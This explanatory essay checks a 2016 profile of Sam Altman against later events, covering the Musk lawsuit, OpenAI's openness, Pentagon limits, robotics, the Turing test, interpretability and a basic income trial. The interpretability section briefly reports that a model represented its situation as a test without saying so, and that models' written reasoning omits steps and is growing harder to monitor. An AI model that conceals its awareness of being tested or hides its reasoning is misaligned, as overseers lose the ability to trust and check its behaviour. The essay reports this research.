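Musk had asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and order up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Ruwitch (2026) reported. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arguments at the trial. Musk told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity." OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he could not control the company. Brockman revealed that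 his stake was worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that the founders had not thought any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are."

After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept its word. IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours* reports that Musk's lead lawyer, asked for his reaction, said, "Appeal." A win for Musk would not have created an elected board, because he was suing over promises he said the founders had made to him as a donor.

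### What "open" meant

Marcus's other main charge is that OpenAI "traded on the notion of being open" although it knew by May 2016 that its name was misleading, and that Altman chose not to correct the impression. The emails suggest that the founders knew even earlier. In January 2016 a critic wrote to Musk that he, Altman and others at OpenAI were praising open-source AI in interviews, and warned that sharing everything might be dangerous. Sutskever answered in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes," and Musk agreed.

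That supports Marcus, since Altman received an email saying that the openness he was praising was temporary and useful for hiring. But OpenAI did not hide that its openness had limits. Karpathy had already told an interviewer that the name was a misnomer. In March 2016, when a fact-checker at Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example with a dangerous technology. Careful readers could have learned of these limits, but not that the openness was partly a way to recruit people.

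Altman's email to the board on 1 October 2022 is more damaging. He wanted OpenAI to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before its rival Stability or anyone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded." OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to keep a few companies from controlling AI, but Altman was recommending openness as a way to hold back competitors. In February 2025 he wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August of that year, OpenAI released two language models that anyone could download and run.

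### Limits on military work

Friend also recorded Altman talking about the Defense Department, in a passage reprinted in *Chris Lynch and Sam Altman have/had a professional relationship*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Lynch, who ran the department's digital division, had told Altman that it would have been good to talk about OpenAI. Altman said there were "some things we will never do with the Department of Defense," without specifying them in that passage, but he said he felt conflicted because the department had "the world's best cyber command."

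Altman had to be more specific in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI signed its own agreement (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Altman said the Pentagon would respect limits that Fortune (2026) described as essentially the same as Anthropic's. Marantz said Altman had publicly supported Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract.

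Days later Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," according to another article in Fortune (2026). He announced new wording that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he also pledged OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal.

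The agreement doesn't contradict what Altman said in 2016, because OpenAI says there are still things it will not do for the military. But he and the Pentagon settled those limits between themselves in a hurry, and the public had a say only by objecting afterward.

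## What the profile expected of AI, and what happened

When Gruber reread the profile in March 2023, he copied out two paragraphs about AI. Those paragraphs, and a remark about a stipend that Lashinsky quoted in 2016, contain half a dozen ideas that can now be checked against ten years of events. Few of them were strict forecasts. Nobody gave a date, and some of the wording is Friend's paraphrase rather than Altman's own words.

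OpenAI also set out its plans independently of Friend's profile, publishing four technical goals on 20 June 2016. It wanted to build a household robot, an agent that understands language, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. It also wanted a way to measure how well an AI agent achieves what its user intends across many environments.

### A robot that sets the table

Friend wrote that OpenAI's immediate goals included a household robot "able to set and clear a table." OpenAI's published goals were vaguer. It wanted to get a robot built by another company to do "basic housework." Engineers could already program robots for particular chores, but OpenAI hoped learning algorithms would become reliable enough for one robot to do many of them.

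OpenAI spent about four years on robotics. Its best-known result, from October 2019, was a five-fingered hand that had the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice and could solve a Rubik's Cube between 20% and 60% of the time. OpenAI gave up on robotics a year later, though this became public only in 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* quotes Zaremba, one of the founders, as saying that a shortage of data had held the work back. He had come to think that pretraining, in which a model first learns general patterns from a large amount of existing data, gave a model "IQ points" a hundred times more cheaply.

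OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found it advertising for engineers to train models for its partners' robots. One partner, the start-up Figure, left the partnership in February 2025 to develop its own robot AI. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, reports that OpenAI is now building a humanoid itself and that Altman has said the "brain" is harder to make than the body.

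In November 2026, OpenAI disbanded its robotics team for the second time. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the company said its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had proved able to control robots directly, so it had moved the researchers to the teams that build those models. OpenAI had registered a booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty. Altman aims to demonstrate the humanoid publicly for the first time in 2027.

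Other companies have come closer to a robot that does housework. In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes around San Francisco Bay that its humanoid robots had never entered and set them to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed 56% of the trials, according to Salvador (2026), *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. To pass the living room test, a robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. But Figure ran the test itself, and it had trained the robots on the same three chores in other places.

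The chores did not include setting a table, which adds the problem of breakable dishes. 1X's home robot NEO has hands that can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. No robot in these trials was dependable enough to handle dishes unsupervised, and OpenAI has still not met a goal that Friend called immediate in 2016.

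### The Turing test

Friend wrote that one of OpenAI's longer-term goals was a general system that could pass the Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to decide whether a machine could count as intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to be taken for the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

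In 2023, Gruber wrote, "To my mind, OpenAI's GPT chat passes the Turing test." He added that artificial general intelligence was "nascent" but had already arrived. He based this on his impression from using the chatbot and did not claim to have run a test.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Interrogators talked to a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The analysis covers 1,023 of these games. If the interrogators had been guessing, they would have chosen each AI system as the human in about half of its games.

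| System | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to adopt a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the real people were when it had the persona, but it usually lost without it. GPT-4o, released a year after Gruber's post, did no better than ELIZA, so the ordinary chatbot he was using would probably have failed. He was closer to the truth about what the underlying model could do. In an earlier, easier version of the test, where each interrogator talked to only one witness, people took GPT-4 with a persona for a human 54% of the time.

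By the usual standard, AI met this goal within nine years. The way it did so differed somewhat from Friend's description of an AI that convinces people through "the way it reasons and reacts." Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona was a quiet 19-year-old who used slang, wrote very short replies and did not know much about the world. GPT-4.5 passed partly because the persona concealed the model's knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine is rather than directly measuring its intelligence.

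### Discovery and curiosity

Altman already thought in 2016 that passing for human was too low a bar. In Friend's paraphrase, he believed a true general AI should do something like discover new physics or invent a kind of art, "simply to gratify its own itch to know and to make." AI has since done work of this kind, but not to satisfy an urge of its own.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certifies it as correct.

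That is a discovery, but it does not show that Claude was curious, because the question was already famous and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. To test for curiosity, researchers would have to let a system choose its own questions and see whether it kept returning to one that nobody had set or rewarded. Even a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on the writing of curious people might imitate them without being curious.

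OpenAI's later definition of AGI omits curiosity and is based only on economically valuable work. A company can measure such work more easily than curiosity, and customers will pay for it whether or not the system is curious.

### Learning as a baby does

In 2016 many researchers trained AI by supervised learning, showing a system labeled examples and correcting its mistakes. Friend gave the example of telling a system, "That's a dog, not a cat." OpenAI wanted its systems to teach themselves how things work, and Friend asked Altman if he meant the way a baby does. Altman replied that babies "take years to learn anything interesting," and that researchers who stumbled on a baby's algorithm would get bored and shut it down.

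This was close to OpenAI's real plan. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*, Brockman recalled writing down three steps in November 2015: solve reinforcement learning, solve unsupervised learning, and gradually learn more complicated things. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when they work, while in unsupervised learning, it finds patterns in unlabeled data.

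Today's language models use both methods, but in the opposite order. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, so in that sense the model does teach itself. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. Rewarding the answers people prefer brings back some of the human correction that OpenAI had hoped to do without.

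A baby, though, learns by looking at things and handling them long before it can read, while a language model starts from what people have worked out and written down. OpenAI's robotics team tried something closer to the baby's method. Zaremba said they had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data the robots generated themselves. When that proved slow, OpenAI shut the effort down, much as Altman had joked that researchers would.

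Robot makers have since moved toward learning from people too. Figure first trains its model on a large collection of recorded human behavior. When it skipped this stage in an otherwise identical model, that model succeeded in only 9% of trials in the 30 homes. OpenAI was right that systems would learn without labels, but it underestimated how much they would need to learn from people.

### What a network is doing

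Altman's remark about neural networks was about Hal9000, a bot Y Combinator was using to help sift applications, not about OpenAI's research. The bot had trained itself on earlier applications and how those companies turned out. When Friend asked what it was looking for, Altman said, "I have no idea." He called it unsettling that you don't know what such networks are doing "and they can't tell you."

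He had no idea because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. As Amodei has explained, ordinary software does something because a person programmed it to, and generative AI doesn't work that way. Interpretability researchers try to work backward from the numbers inside a model, called "activations," to what the model is representing.

They can now read some of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must carry much of the information in the original. The training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. They used this technique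 before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. A tool from Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, needs less computation and picks out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing, though researchers have to filter out spurious words.

No one can yet fully explain a large model, and two leading teams have stopped making that their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and his co-authors, explains that Google DeepMind's researchers turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change by Anthropic's team.

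The other half of Altman's complaint, that networks can't tell you what they are doing, may still be partly true. Chatbots will explain themselves at length, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out part of what led to the answer. Lindsey warns that the omissions are growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the steps down, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

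Altman is evidently still interested in the problem. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with the interpretability company Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work there. Altman's "no idea" is too strong for 2026, but nobody could yet fully answer Friend's question for a sizable model.

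### The stipend

Altman hoped that a stipend for everyone would free the one person in a million who could create the next Apple, and he later helped pay for a large trial of the idea. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in cash through OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman founded, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

The trial ran from 2020 to 2023 (The 19th, 2024). *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,000 participants aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, in and around Dallas and Chicago. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment was worth about 40% of recipients' household income.

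Vivalt and colleagues' revised results, from January 2026, show that people who got the larger payments worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,800 a year less, excluding the payments. Their labor market participation was 4.1 percentage points lower. They spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not find better jobs. Their well-being improved in the first year, then fell back to the comparison group's level. OpenResearch, quoted in Futurism, similarly found that reductions in stress and food insecurity faded after the first year. It also emphasized that recipients had more freedom to make decisions that suited their lives, but that cash could not fix chronic illness, lack of childcare or expensive housing.

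Recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but the estimated effect on whether they started one was close to zero. That is mildly discouraging for Altman's theory, though the trial was too small to test it. If one person in a million would use a stipend to create the next Apple, a trial with 1,000 recipients has about one chance in a thousand of including such a person.

The trial also took place in an economy that still needed people to work, and the recipients knew the money would stop after three years. Working less is a drawback in such an economy, because somebody has to produce what the money buys. If robots did all the work, people could work less without reducing output, and that might be the whole point of the stipend. The results are useful to a government considering cash payments now, but they can't show whether Altman's stipend would work in the future economy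 he had in mind.

### Language models and the cost of computing

Language was only one of the four goals in June 2016, and OpenAI knew it was a hard one. It saw promising methods for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but none for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. ChatGPT later did all three. Nothing in the document or in the passages Gruber copied suggests that a model could acquire such abilities by predicting text. OpenAI did admit, correctly, that "our current ideas will not be enough."

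OpenAI's founders were also wrong about the order in which progress would come. They treated robots and games as places to develop general learning methods, and expected progress on one project to help the others. It did, but mostly through work on language. Brockman said in 2020 that GPT-3, a model trained on text, was OpenAI's first general-purpose system that was immediately worth money. In 2026 the company was connecting a descendant of GPT-3 to robots. Even at the start of that year, the company told Shao, its researchers had assumed that robots would need something more like Sora, its video generator.

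The June 2016 goals also did not include the cost of computing, which later became OpenAI's main reason for taking investors' money. In 2015, its backers pledged a total of $1 billion. By November 2026, according to Shao, its operating losses had reached a reported $10.9 billion in a single quarter.
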